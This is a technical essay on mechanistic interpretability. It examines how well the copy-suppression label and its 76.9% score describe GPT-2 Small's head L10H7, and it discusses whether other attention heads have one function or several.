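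KL divergence is still a reasonable choice. For small effects, the score behaves like R² in a regression, the share of variance that a model accounts for, and an R² of 0.77 is respectable in most fields. But the typical error is nearly half the size of the head's effect, and readers told that a description explains 77% of that effect will probably imagine an error of 23%.

### What the average hides

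Because positions where the head has a large effect dominate the score, it may not describe a typical position. The numbers below are invented.

| Share of positions | Average divergence under mean ablation | Effect explained | Average divergence under CSPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.200 | 88% | 0.024 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 60% | 0.002 |

Over all positions, the average divergence is 0.01475 under mean ablation and 0.0031 under CSPA, which gives a score of 79%. However, the 5% of positions with the strongest effect account for 68% of the total divergence. At the other 95%, the description explains only 60% of the effect, and the average score per position is 61%.

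Both averages are valid. The 79% figure measures how close the model's output would stay to the original if copy suppression replaced the head, while the 61% figure measures how much of the head's effect is copy suppression at a position picked at random.

The paper's plot of 100 groups of completions partly addresses this, because it shows where the description does well. Giving the middle group's score in the text would also have helped, since readers are likely to remember only the headline figure.

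A margin of error would also help, but McDougall and colleagues give none for the 76.9% figure. If a small share of completions has much of the weight in the score, a different sample of documents could change it noticeably. Dahiya and Blondin were more careful in their study of Pythia. When they replaced the output of the heads that copy the repeated name, they calculated intervals by resampling first the sentence templates and then the prompts within them. The gap between the correct and the repeated name improved in all four models, with every interval above zero. A stricter measure, which also required the correct name to gain on a third, unrelated name, had an interval above zero in only two of the four. Dahiya and Blondin based their general conclusion on the gap and reported the weaker result beside it.

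### Scores of other heads

A score of 76.9% means little unless we know what a head that does not suppress copies would score. McDougall and colleagues reasoned that heads that aren't negative heads should score lower. L10H7 did score highest among the 36 heads in layers 9 to 11, but many of the others exceeded 50%.

The paper leaves out earlier layers because the direct effects there are small. According to a footnote, removing the direct effect of any head in layers 0 to 8 except L8H10 raises the average loss by less than 0.05. The same footnote puts L10H7's direct effect above 0.05, but the main text gives 0.0102, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

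McDougall and colleagues ran one version of the ablation that keeps only the negative component along each source token's unembedding vector, and another that keeps positive components as well. A copying head writes along the vector of the token it attends to, so it should score well in the version that keeps positive components, which would explain some of the high scores. The version that keeps only negative components is the better control because a copying head should score badly in it.

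The QK part of the ablation is also an easy test for any late head. A head that attends mostly to a few likely continuations will lose little when the ablation averages out the rest, whether it promotes those tokens or suppresses them. A score above 50% is also easy to reach because of the squaring. An ablation can score 50% while preserving only 29% of a head's effect.

One way to allow for the baseline is to calculate how much of the gap between it and a perfect score L10H7 covers. If a typical unrelated head scored a hypothetical 50%, L10H7's 76.9% would cover 26.9 of the remaining 50 points, or 54%. The real baseline should come from heads that a researcher has good reason to think do something else.

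L10H7 has the highest score, which supports the claim that copy suppression describes this head better than it describes its neighbours. The ranking doesn't show that 76.9 points of the score are due to copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues recognised the problem. In the 2023 version of their paper, they direct readers to a more destructive test of where the head attends, and in the 2024 version they mention ongoing experiments that should give other heads lower scores. But they report the destructive test only for L10H7, so it provides no baseline either.

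### Attention taken from the intact head

Because CSPA keeps the intact model's attention weights, the score can't measure how well the description predicts them. Suppose L10H7 gives " love" an attention weight of 0.6 in one text and 0.1 in another, although the earlier layers predict the word about equally strongly in both. The three steps of copy suppression don't imply this sixfold difference, but CSPA reproduces it because it copies both weights from the head.

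CSPA likewise fixes the direction of the vector the head writes but takes its length from the intact head. The score therefore measures how well the description works when the head supplies the timing and strength of the suppression. Someone with only the written description would have to guess both, and would probably get a much lower score.

This is a measurable version of what McDougall and colleagues admit they do not explain, namely precisely when copy suppression is active and how strong it is. It also makes the words "at least" doubtful. They have a reasonable basis, because the OV part of the ablation deletes some of the suppression of related word forms, and a procedure that kept it would presumably score higher. But a procedure that also had to predict the attention would score lower, and the published number does not reflect that drop.

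### Rebuilding the attention from predictions

McDougall and colleagues ran such a procedure and reported it in an appendix. If L10H7 attends to a token because the earlier layers predict it, one should be able to reconstruct its attention from those predictions alone. For each source token T, they kept only the part of the destination state that lies along T's unembedding vector. If û_T is that vector scaled to length one, the state x_i becomes

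(x_i · û_T) û_T

They recalculated the attention score for T from this reduced state, and did the same for every other source token. They did not change the OV circuit, so the head still wrote its usual output for each token it attended to. The right comparison is therefore the 95.2% for the QK part of CSPA, not the 76.9% for both parts together.

| What determines the attention | Effect explained |
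|---|---|
| Intact attention, kept only for the 5% of source tokens the model predicts most strongly | 95.2% |
| The prediction of each source token alone | 25% |
| The prediction of each source token and its related forms, with a learned adjustment for each token | 61% |

The fall from 95.2% to 25% is the strongest evidence in the paper against a simple reading of copy suppression. The tokens that matter for the head's behavior are nearly always strongly predicted, but the strength of a token's prediction, measured along its own unembedding vector, is a poor guide to how much attention the head gives it.

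To find out why, McDougall and colleagues looked at the worst failures. Many involved proper nouns and similar words. The intact head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word about nine times as often as the rebuilt one did. For each source token, they then used the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of all its related forms, so that a prediction of " prison" could draw attention to " prisons". They also learned two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, one to multiply its attention score and one to add to it. They did not use the test text to fit these numbers. Together, the two changes raised the score to 61%.

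The improvement is real, but part of it comes from outside the description. The fit uses two numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, about 100,000 values in total, and the added number can increase attention to a token whether or not the model predicts it. The 61% therefore supports the claim that L10H7 responds to predictions and also attends more to some tokens than others regardless of predictions. McDougall and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed, so it is unclear whether related forms account for most of the improvement.

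The 25% figure does not mean that copy suppression explains only a quarter of the head. The description requires the head to attend to tokens that earlier layers predict, but not to detect those predictions through the unembedding vector alone. The layers that make a prediction may write other information at the same time, and the head could use that instead.

### The unexplained part of the query

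There is good evidence that L10H7 also uses other information. McDougall and colleagues tested the query as they had tested the key, on the most attended tokens in the completions where the head was most useful. Keeping only the part of the query parallel to the attended token's unembedding vector lowered the attention considerably in many cases, so the perpendicular part must matter too. They say they are not sure what it represents.

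A perpendicular signal could indicate a second function. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with only the perpendicular part of the query and compared the two changes in attention for each prompt. If the head sometimes attended for a reason unrelated to the prediction, then in some cases keeping only the unembedding direction should destroy the attention, while keeping only the perpendicular part should leave it almost unchanged. Such cases were rare. The perpendicular part generally mattered more where the unembedding direction did too, which suggests that the two work together.

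Experiments on the IOI task support this. McDougall and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from earlier components to see why L10H7 attends more to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. The largest contributions came from L9H6 and L9H9, the two name movers in layer 9. Within their outputs, the part perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding vector was slightly more important than the part along it, so the heads that predict the correct name also supply the unexplained signal.

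The prediction still has a causal effect on L10H7's attention. When McDougall and colleagues added scaled copies of L9H9's output to the state from which L10H7 computes its query, L10H7's attention to the correct name rose. It also rose when they added only the part of that output along the name's unembedding vector. When they replaced what L10H7 receives from the name movers with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names, the gap between its attention to the two names shrank to 0.08 on average.

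These results make an unrelated trigger unlikely, at least for names, but they don't show what the perpendicular signal contains. It could mark that a copying head made the prediction, which would fit copy suppression well. It could also mark that the predicted word is a name, which would be a reason to restore part of the original label. Both are guesses.

### Other functions or missed copy suppression

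McDougall and colleagues interpret the 61% result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that it clearly shows L10H7 has "other important functions". Two sentences later, they suggest that the failures occur because their projection doesn't detect cases where the head should suppress a copy, not because the head is doing an entirely different task.

The evidence for this second reading comes from 57 of 6,000 completions, in which the rebuilt attention left a KL divergence of at least 0.1 from the original model. In 39 of the 57, or 68%, the head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word. The researchers say this is far above the rate in ordinary text. Since the repeated words that L10H7 suppresses are often names of people, places and companies, such as " Adobe" and " Beijing", they take the capitalised words as a sign of copy suppression that the projection missed.

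This is plausible, but the capital letters don't establish it. A head with a separate rule for proper nouns would produce the same pattern as a copy suppressor that responds unusually strongly to them. The other 18 cases also need an explanation. The 57 are only the largest failures, and thousands of small errors can also lower a description's score considerably. McDougall and colleagues don't report what share of the missing 39% comes from the 57.

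Applying the three conditions from the paper's first test to the 57 completions would be a more direct check. If the earlier layers predicted the capitalised word and L10H7 lowered its logit, the failure lies in the method of rebuilding the attention. If the word was not among the likely continuations, the head is doing something other than copy suppression. One person could check all 57 by hand in an afternoon.

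For now, the weaker of the two conclusions seems safer. The experiments show that L10H7's attention depends on information the description doesn't mention, but they don't show that this information serves another function.

### Later work on the head

No later study appears to have recomputed the 76.9% figure or proposed a description of L10H7 that scores higher, but two studies have tested the label in other ways.

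*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break down the combined output of the attention heads in each layer of GPT-2 Small. These networks are trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In layer 10, the paper found features that are activated by earlier occurrences of a token and strongly lower that token's logit. L10H7 contributed most to these features. This is useful support for the claim that L10H7 does copy suppression, because the autoencoders were not built to look for it. However, the result does not show what share of L10H7's output is suppression.

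*Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a reproducibility study by Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), is the closest thing to a re-test. It examines L10H7 and L11H10 on prompts that contain a false statement. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 Small usually repeats the false answer. Earlier research found that strengthening these two heads makes the true answer more common, and described them as heads for recalling facts. If they are instead doing copy suppression, they would simply make whatever answer the model was about to copy less likely.

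Campregher and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the stated answer by a factor α and counted the true answers over 10,000 prompts.

| α | 0 | 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

When the prompt contains a false statement, strengthening the heads by up to a factor of 10 looks like it improves recall. The researchers then replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the heads now reduced the share of true answers to below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. It should have done little harm if the heads recalled facts or suppressed only falsehoods. The heads suppressed the stated answer whether it was true or false, as copy suppression implies.

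They also noticed that 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts contain the true answer in the subject of the sentence. At a factor of 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts and 23% of the others. Much of the apparent recall therefore seems to be copying from another part of the prompt, once the heads have suppressed the false answer.

This experiment is a good test of what the two heads write on text unlike the IOI sentences, but it doesn't test why they attend where they do, because the researchers set the attention strength by hand. A factor of 10 can also push an attention weight well above 1, which never happens in an ordinary run. The prompts also cover another narrow task. Randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect at moderate factors, so the result depends on these two heads.

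Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by the kind of answer required, such as a place, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2 Small, both heads worked against the false answer in every category, but by amounts that varied considerably. These amounts depended far more on the category of the answer than on the category of the subject. The three steps of copy suppression do not account for this variation, so they do not predict how strongly L10H7 suppresses a token.

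## Deciding whether a head has one function or several

Every head computes a single mathematical function, because its weights are fixed. In practice, deciding whether a head has one function or several means checking whether one short rule describes its behaviour on all kinds of text. Researchers call a head monosemantic if it has a single role and polysemantic if it has several unrelated ones. McDougall and colleagues describe L10H7 as having "one main role across the entire training distribution", although part of its attention remains unexplained.

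Researchers can mistakenly split one function in two, as happened with the narrow labels for L10H7, or give one label to a head that does two things. In the second case, someone who removed a head labelled only for continuing numbered lists might also make the model worse at producing acronyms, without knowing why.

A very broad label doesn't avoid either problem. A single label is useful only if it rules out some behavior, and "copies information from earlier tokens" is true of nearly every head, so it doesn't help anyone predict what a particular head will do.

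### Inspecting every head in GPT-2 Small

The broadest evidence that most heads do several things comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper that found token-suppressing features in layer 10. For each layer, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the outputs of all twelve heads, placed end to end. If z is the resulting list of 768 numbers, the autoencoder approximates it as

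z ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction for feature i, f_i is the feature's strength at the current position, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero. In layer 10, about 16 features are active at a time on average, few enough to study one by one.

Because the heads' outputs lie side by side in z, each direction d_i divides into twelve slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. The researchers used the lengths of the slices to estimate how much of feature i comes from head k:

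share = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

For each of the 144 heads, an annotator looked at the ten features with the largest share from that head and judged whether they were related.

| Ten top features | Number of heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Mixed | 118 |

The researchers found 14 candidates for heads with a single function and concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. The figure drops to 85% if the eight heads with minor exceptions also count as having a single function.

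The result also depends on how broadly the annotator defined "related". All ten features of L5H10 respond to the topic of the text and raise the logits of words on that topic. The annotator classed the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but the paper acknowledges that "context head" would be a plausible single label.

The paper calls its count of polysemantic heads a lower bound, since a head with ten related features might have an unrelated one further down the list. The count could also be too high. The researchers note that ten features may be too few to reveal a pattern, and that an autoencoder can learn misleading features.

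Another weakness of the ranking is that it measures how much of a feature comes from a head, not how much of the head's output goes into the feature. A rare feature written by one head can therefore outrank a common feature that several heads share. The 90% figure is decent evidence that most heads in GPT-2 Small don't fit a single short label, but it isn't a reliable count.

The inspection adds little about the two negative heads. Neither L10H7 nor L11H10 appears in the paper's table of notable heads, though the table lists other heads in both layers, including six in layer 10. The autoencoders may also miss some of what these heads write. Replacing a late layer's attention output with the autoencoder's approximation raised the logit difference on IOI prompts, as removing the negative heads does. The researchers suspect that features for these heads are missing, but did not investigate further.

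### Two unrelated behaviours in one head

To check their conclusions without autoencoders, the researchers tested L10H2. Its top features suggested that it copies a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and predicts the string of characters at the end of a web address. They built a synthetic dataset for each behaviour and ablated the twelve heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating L10H2 affected the loss the most on both datasets.

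This shows that L10H2 is involved in both tasks, but not that it has two functions. L10H7 also affects two tasks that look unrelated, but one rule covers both. The better argument for two functions in L10H2 is that a copied digit has a source in the text, while the characters of a new web address usually don't. Recording where L10H2 attends on each dataset, and which logits it raises, would test this directly.

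The evidence is more detailed for a head in Pythia-1.4B. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) classed a head as a successor head if its OV circuit favoured the correct next item for more than half of a set of numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

Like the copying check for name movers, the definition can't show what else a head does, because it tests only tokens that have a successor. Gould and colleagues therefore studied the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B, L12H0, on 128 random passages from the Pile. At each position, they mean-ablated the head's direct effect and recorded the change in loss. They then sorted the cases where the head had helped, using rules that a program can check.

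| Behaviour | Rule |
|---|---|
| Succession | The next token is the successor of one of the five tokens the head attends to most |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most attended token |
| Copying | The next token has already occurred and is one of the five most attended |
| Greater-than | The next token comes later in a series than one of the five most attended, but is not a case of succession |

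Succession accounted for 38.2% of the loss reduction. Acronyms, copying and greater-than cases together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of the four rules. The label "successor head" therefore accurately describes the head's largest known behaviour but leaves out much of what it does.

Some of the four behaviours could share a label. The head's OV circuit favours later items in a series over earlier ones, so a slightly looser definition of succession could include the greater-than cases. It's much harder to find a rule that covers both predicting "Tuesday" after "Monday" and predicting "OSD" when the head attends to "Defense". Gould and colleagues describe this combination as the cleanest example so far of a component in a large language model with two distinct behaviours.

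The percentages are less certain than the existence of two behaviours. The rules depend on where the head attends and what the next token is, but not on which logits the head raised. A case could count as succession even if the head had reduced the loss by lowering a wrong token's logit. Some matches may also be accidental, since there are five attended tokens to choose from.

### One function under several names

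L9H9 in GPT-2 Small is a more encouraging case for a single label. It is one of the three name movers in the IOI study, and it has a second label from a different task. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should complete with "WVZ", and used 800 unusual acronyms so that the model could not rely on memorisation.

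L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4 contributed most to the model's predictions. When the model is about to predict a letter, these heads attend mainly to the capital at the start of the corresponding word and raise the logit of that letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues named them letter mover heads.

For L9H9, "name mover" and "letter mover" seem to describe the same operation. The head copies a name on IOI prompts, and on acronym prompts it attends to " W" and raises the logit of "W". The rule "raise the logit of the attended token, with or without its leading space" covers both. The feature-based inspection of GPT-2 Small supports this, listing L9H9 as a candidate for a single function: copying, usually of names, with some induction.

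However, L9H9 is the only head in both groups. The other two main name movers, L9H6 and L10H0, are not letter movers. If name movers copied every kind of token equally well, the groups would probably overlap more. The heads may share a copying operation, but they probably differ in which tokens they copy well or in when they attend to them.

García-Carrasco and colleagues also checked the OV weights, but the results don't settle the question for L9H9. The table for L8H11 alone shows only a slight tendency to turn a capital letter with a leading space into the same letter without one. The pattern becomes clear when they add the tables of all four heads, but the sum doesn't show how much each head contributes. L9H9 might supply most of the pattern or very little of it.

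Copying may describe what L9H9 writes on both tasks, but its attention depends on different signals in each. On IOI prompts, earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. On acronym prompts, the letter movers use the letters already written to find the next word. For the first letter, they can use only position, which the model seems to infer partly from how strongly earlier heads attend to the start of the text.

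Acronyms would be a good third test for L10H7. L8H11 and L9H9 can make "W" a strong prediction before layer 10, and a related token, " W", is already in the text. If copy suppression extends to related forms, L10H7 should attend to " W" and lower the logit of "W". The name hypothesis gives no reason to expect this. García-Carrasco and colleagues noticed some heads that seem to work against the correct letter and compared them to negative name movers, but left them for future study.

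Two behaviours can look different only because the rule used to describe them is stated in terms of exact tokens. An induction head that completes literal repetitions may also match passages that are only similar. HeadVis, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread as a tool for exploring attention heads, suggests that this "fuzzy" induction is ordinary induction performed on features instead of tokens. The HeadVis induction score covers only literal copying, so a head that follows the same rule on features could still score poorly.

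Two heads with the same label can also differ. L5H1 and L5H5 in GPT-2 Small are both induction heads, but their top autoencoder features suggested that L5H1 needs a longer match with earlier text. The researchers tested this by varying the number of matching tokens before the one to be predicted. With a single matching token, L5H1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction predicts, compared with about 0.7 for L5H5. With longer matches, L5H1's share rose above 0.7.

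They then took real examples of longer matches from the training distribution and changed one token so that only a single token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's remained at 0.43. A test on long repeated sequences could easily fail to show this difference, because almost every position in the second half has a long match.

### Altered IOI prompts

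An average can hide variation even within a single task. Wang and colleagues did not determine what kind of positional information the IOI circuit's induction heads send about the repeated name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that they signal whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and", since the layer 5 features that mattered most responded to this difference.

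To test this, the researchers changed the prompts and transferred the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the repeated name. One set of altered prompts had different names and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". For this set, 93% of the logit difference remained, relative to setting these outputs to zero.

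Replacing only "and" with "alongside" preserved 43%. Other replacements preserved between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"). The templates quoted earlier all join the first two names with "and", so generating more prompts from them would not have revealed that the result depends on that word.

The order of the names matters too. L8H6 affects where name mover heads such as L9H9 attend. In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", it reduces L9H9's attention to the second name, "Mary", which is the wrong answer. If the prompt begins "When Mary and John" instead, it increases L9H9's attention to the second name, now "John", which is the correct answer. A researcher might give the head one label for inhibiting the wrong name and another for promoting the right one.

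L8H6 may follow a single rule in both cases, directing attention to the name on the other side of "and" from the repeated one. This is an inference, because the experiment measured attention only to the second name. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in the relevant part of the attention score, so the rule also leaves a fair amount unexplained.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite two other studies that found variation across IOI prompts. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits form recurring families. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the published IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. These findings are a reason to report results separately for each template, but they don't show that individual heads change function between templates, because different sets of connections can carry out the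 same computation.

### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that possibility by changing how common the tokens in a copying task were. The model had to copy a token from an earlier sequence, so after "A B C D ... A B C" it should predict "D". They divided Pythia's vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control that sampled tokens by frequency.

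They ran ACDC, a method that repeatedly removes the connections with the least effect on the output, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three separate extractions per condition on each model, across five conditions, gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. From these results alone, a researcher could have concluded that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

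In the transfer test, however, Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated each circuit on every band and found that connections specific to one band also improved performance on the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands gave consistent results. The researchers call the misleading structural difference "phantom specialization".

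Repeated extractions from the same band also produced different circuits, which is part of the explanation. If two connections can do the same job, a pruning method may keep either one, and a small change in the input can affect which one it keeps. So in comparisons such as the one between name movers and letter movers, a head may appear on one list and not the other partly because of the method or the threshold.

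Failing to find specialisation is informative only if the test could have found it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six trained models. The circuit tests detected both the structural and the functional difference.

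In the Pythia models, the test could reliably detect a band-specific accuracy advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The test also didn't examine features inside a component, so it could miss a head that uses different parts of its output for rare and common tokens while remaining in the same circuit. The main result concerns one copying task, although a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supported it.

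Some tests of a circuit keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, while others keep only the selected connections. The first kind raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. The equivalent mistake for a single head would be to keep its whole output and credit the result to a rule that describes only part of it.

### Heads whose role depends on other heads

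The doubts that *Causal Head Gating* raises about fixed roles come from a method that multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task. The method trains the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once towards 0.

A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays high despite the push towards 0, and "interfering" if it stays low despite the push towards 1. If the gate follows the push in both cases, the head is irrelevant to the task. The researchers ran the method ten times for each combination of model and task, using four Llama 3 models and tasks in mathematics, syntax and common-sense reasoning.

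Across the tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few had the same role in all ten. Depending on the model, only 0.7% to 1.5% of heads were always facilitating on syntax, compared with 18.3% to 38.3% on mathematics. The researchers propose that roles vary between runs because heads take part in overlapping groups that can each do the task.

The contrast between "at least once" and "always" exaggerates the instability somewhat. Suppose the runs are independent and each has a 10% chance of labeling a head as facilitating. The head then has a 65% chance of getting that label at least once in ten runs. A head with a 90% chance in each run has only a 35% chance of getting it in all ten. The share of runs in which each head had each role would be more informative.

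A head's role in a task is also different from the function it computes. If two heads copy the same name, either may be enough for the task, so one run can keep the first head and another run the second, even though both still copy names. Similarly, L10H7 can change from hindering the IOI task to helping it once the name movers are removed, while still doing copy suppression.

The researchers acknowledge that their method shows which heads matter but not what they compute. Its results are therefore good evidence against labels that describe a contribution to a task, such as "helps with syntax", but weaker evidence against labels that describe a computation, such as "lowers a predicted token that has already appeared". The runs also varied the random seed but kept the same task and kind of text.

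Another experiment in the same paper did vary the format of the prompt. The researchers trained gates to preserve a model's ability to infer a task from examples while removing its ability to follow written instructions, then tested the gates on a task left out of the training. When that task was turning singular words into plurals, accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% with examples, but from 98% to zero with instructions. The difference between the two sets of heads had a clear effect here, unlike in the frequency study.

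The separation was less clean in the other direction. Gates trained to preserve instruction following and remove learning from examples reduced accuracy on the instruction prompts from 98% to 21%, so some heads probably serve both formats on this task.

### Choosing one label, two labels or a smaller unit

A researcher with two labels for one head can compare them as follows:

1. **Write down the rules.** State where each label implies that the head will attend and which logits it will change. If a broader rule might cover both, write that down too, before looking at new text.
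2. **Run a transfer test.** Apply each rule to the other kind of text. Check that its conditions are met there, for example with the logit lens.
3. **Ablate the head on both sets.** Compare the effect with that of other heads in the same layer. Then keep only the part of the output that the rule allows and measure how much of the effect remains.
4. **Measure the noise.** Repeat the tests on several samples of each kind of text. A difference between the two kinds means little if samples of the same kind differ just as much.

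Ablation alone can't distinguish one function from two, so the transfer test is also necessary. Ablation is still needed because a rule may describe a pattern that hardly affects the output. The table lists heads whose published results point towards each outcome, although those results don't cover every step.

| Transfer test | Ablation | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specific rule works on both sets | Head matters on both | One label covering both | L10H7 on names and repeated tokens |
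| Each rule works only on its own set | Head matters on both | Two labels, each with its range of text | L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B on series and acronyms |
| A rule works on one set only | Head matters only there | One label limited to that set | Llama-2 heads that suppress on web text but not on random tokens |
| No short rule covers most of the effect | Head matters on both | Label a smaller unit | GPT-2 Small heads with ten unrelated features |

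In a close case, a general rule might preserve 70% of a head's effect on both sets of text, while two narrow rules each preserve 80% on their own set. The narrow rules are more accurate on the text already studied, but they don't cover any other text. Testing the general rule on a third kind of text can settle the choice. If it also works there, it is probably preferable, even though it preserves ten points less. If it fails, it is safer to use two labels and state which text each one covers.

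For a head with many unrelated behaviours, a list of labels soon becomes less useful than a description of the individual features it writes. L10H2, for example, could have one feature for copying digits and another for web addresses. Features can also be misleading, so they still need testing, and the autoencoders don't explain how the heads decide where to attend.

A feature may also belong to more than one head. In a two-layer model, the autoencoder researchers found a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of its variation. Describing that behaviour would require a unit that is smaller than a head's full output but spread across several heads.

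## Writing a description that can be scored on any input

A trained reader can apply the three steps of copy suppression by eye. Given L10H7's attention and output on "All's fair in love and", that reader would agree that the head is suppressing " love". A program can apply the steps only if the description also specifies how strong a prediction must be before the head responds, how much attention follows, and how far the logit falls.

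One way to judge a whole-distribution description is to ask whether a program could use it in place of the head. The program would run the layers before L10H7, apply the written rules to the result, and replace the head's output with the predicted one. The head would run only for comparison. The description leaves unexplained anything the program has to copy from the head.

### What the description must contain

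1. A named body of text and a weighting of its positions. The same description can get very different scores depending on whether every position counts equally or those with a large effect count more.
2. A rule for when the head acts, using only quantities that exist before the head runs. The rule should also cover the positions where the head does nothing.
3. A rule for how strongly the head attends to each source token.
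4. A rule for what the head writes, including both the direction of the vector and its length.
5. A score, with baselines and rival descriptions. The baselines show what an unrelated head or an empty description would get, and the rivals show whether a different rule would do as well.
6. Text held out from the design, meaning documents that nobody looked at while writing or revising the rules.

For L10H7, the three rules could take a form like this:

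ĥ_i = b − Σ_j â_ij c(s_j) û(s_j)

Here ĥ_i is the predicted output at destination i, b is the head's average output, and s_j is the token at source j. The predicted attention from i to j is â_ij, which would be zero wherever the head should not act. How strongly the head suppresses token s when its attention to s is 1 is given by c(s), and û(s) is the unembedding vector of s, scaled to length one. If â is 0.5 and c is 6 for " love", the program subtracts a vector of length 3 in the direction of the unembedding vector for " love".

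### How much of this exists for L10H7

McDougall and colleagues supply some of these items and parts of others. The table judges the description behind the 76.9% score.

| Requirement | Status | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Text and weighting | Supplied | OpenWebText, with divergences averaged over completions, so large effects count most |
| When the head acts | Partly supplied | The 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly |
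| How strongly it attends | Missing | CSPA copies the attention from the head; a separate fitted rule scores 61% |
| What it writes | Partly supplied | A direction for each source token, but the length comes from the head |
| Score, baselines and rivals | Partly supplied | Effect explained, and scores for other heads, but none for rival descriptions |
| Held-out text | Missing | Separate test text only for the fitted attention rule |

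The 5% filter is a poor rule for when the head acts, because it always selects something. Neither name is a likely continuation of "John met Mary at the station and bought a cup of", but in a longer text of this kind the filter would still keep the top 5% of source tokens. The number it keeps also grows with the length of the text, from 5 tokens at position 100 to 50 at position 1,000, and nothing in the three steps implies that the head should act on ten times as many tokens. A fixed threshold, such as a probability above 1%, would avoid both problems, although someone would have to test which threshold works.

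The filter also has no exception for function words. A program that predicts the head's output needs one, although CSPA doesn't, because it measures what the head wrote after attending to " the", which is usually little. The numbers c(s) could provide the exception without a list of words. Ignoring layer normalisation, c(s) can be estimated as the negative of a token's diagonal entry in the OV matrix, divided by the length of its unembedding vector. The estimate should be small for " the" and large for most nouns.

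Rival descriptions would be easy to add. To test the name hypothesis, a researcher could replace the 5% filter with one that keeps only source tokens that are names. For the anti-induction hypothesis, the filter would keep only tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Both versions should keep the same number of source tokens as CSPA, since a filter that keeps more will usually preserve more of the effect. Two controls would help to interpret the results, one that keeps a random 5% of source tokens and one that keeps the 5% that receive the most attention. The second should score close to the maximum possible for a filter of that size.

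Campregher and colleagues compared rival descriptions by testing whether the head suppresses copied answers in general or only false ones, but they used only one kind of prompt.

### Revising the ablation by eye

The researchers used their own judgement in the description mainly when they searched for cases that CSPA had missed and revised it until it captured everything that "looked like" copy suppression. They decided which passages counted as failures and when the work was finished.

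This search finds only one kind of error. Researchers have no reason to revise the ablation when L10H7 does something unrelated to copying, because the passage doesn't look like copy suppression. They also have no reason to revise it when it preserves an effect for the wrong reason. Over many cycles, the ablation will come to match the researchers' idea of copy suppression, which may differ from what the head does.

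The description itself can also change, as it did when the researchers widened it to include related forms such as " prisons" and " prison". That was reasonable, because the forms follow a few rules that a program can check. But if the head had also suppressed " drug" after attending to " cocaine", the researchers could have widened it again to "semantic copy suppression". No passage can count against a description that is widened to fit every exception.

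Repeated revision can also inflate the score by chance. If ten equally good versions of an ablation each had an independent random error of about 2 points in the measured score, the highest-scoring version would look about 3 points better than it is. The real inflation was probably smaller, because successive versions were similar and the researchers chose between them by looking at passages as well as scores.

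Held-out text guards against this inflation and against rules that fit only the passages used to write them. The researcher sets documents aside before the first cycle, freezes the thresholds and the rules for related words after the last one, and then scores the final version once on the held-out documents. The split should be by document, because a name that recurs throughout an article would otherwise appear in both sets. A drop in the score from 77% to 75% means the revisions caused little overfitting, while a drop to 60% means much of the description fits only the passages used to develop it. Anyone who revises the rules after seeing the result needs a new set of held-out documents.

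However, testing on held-out text can't correct a mistaken idea that every experiment supports. The researchers report that they believed for a long time that L10H7's query depended mainly on the predicted token's unembedding vector, because all their results up to then had supported this. Results on new documents would have supported it too. They found the mistake only when they removed everything except that vector from the query and the score fell sharply.

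### Causal scrubbing and the label "induction"

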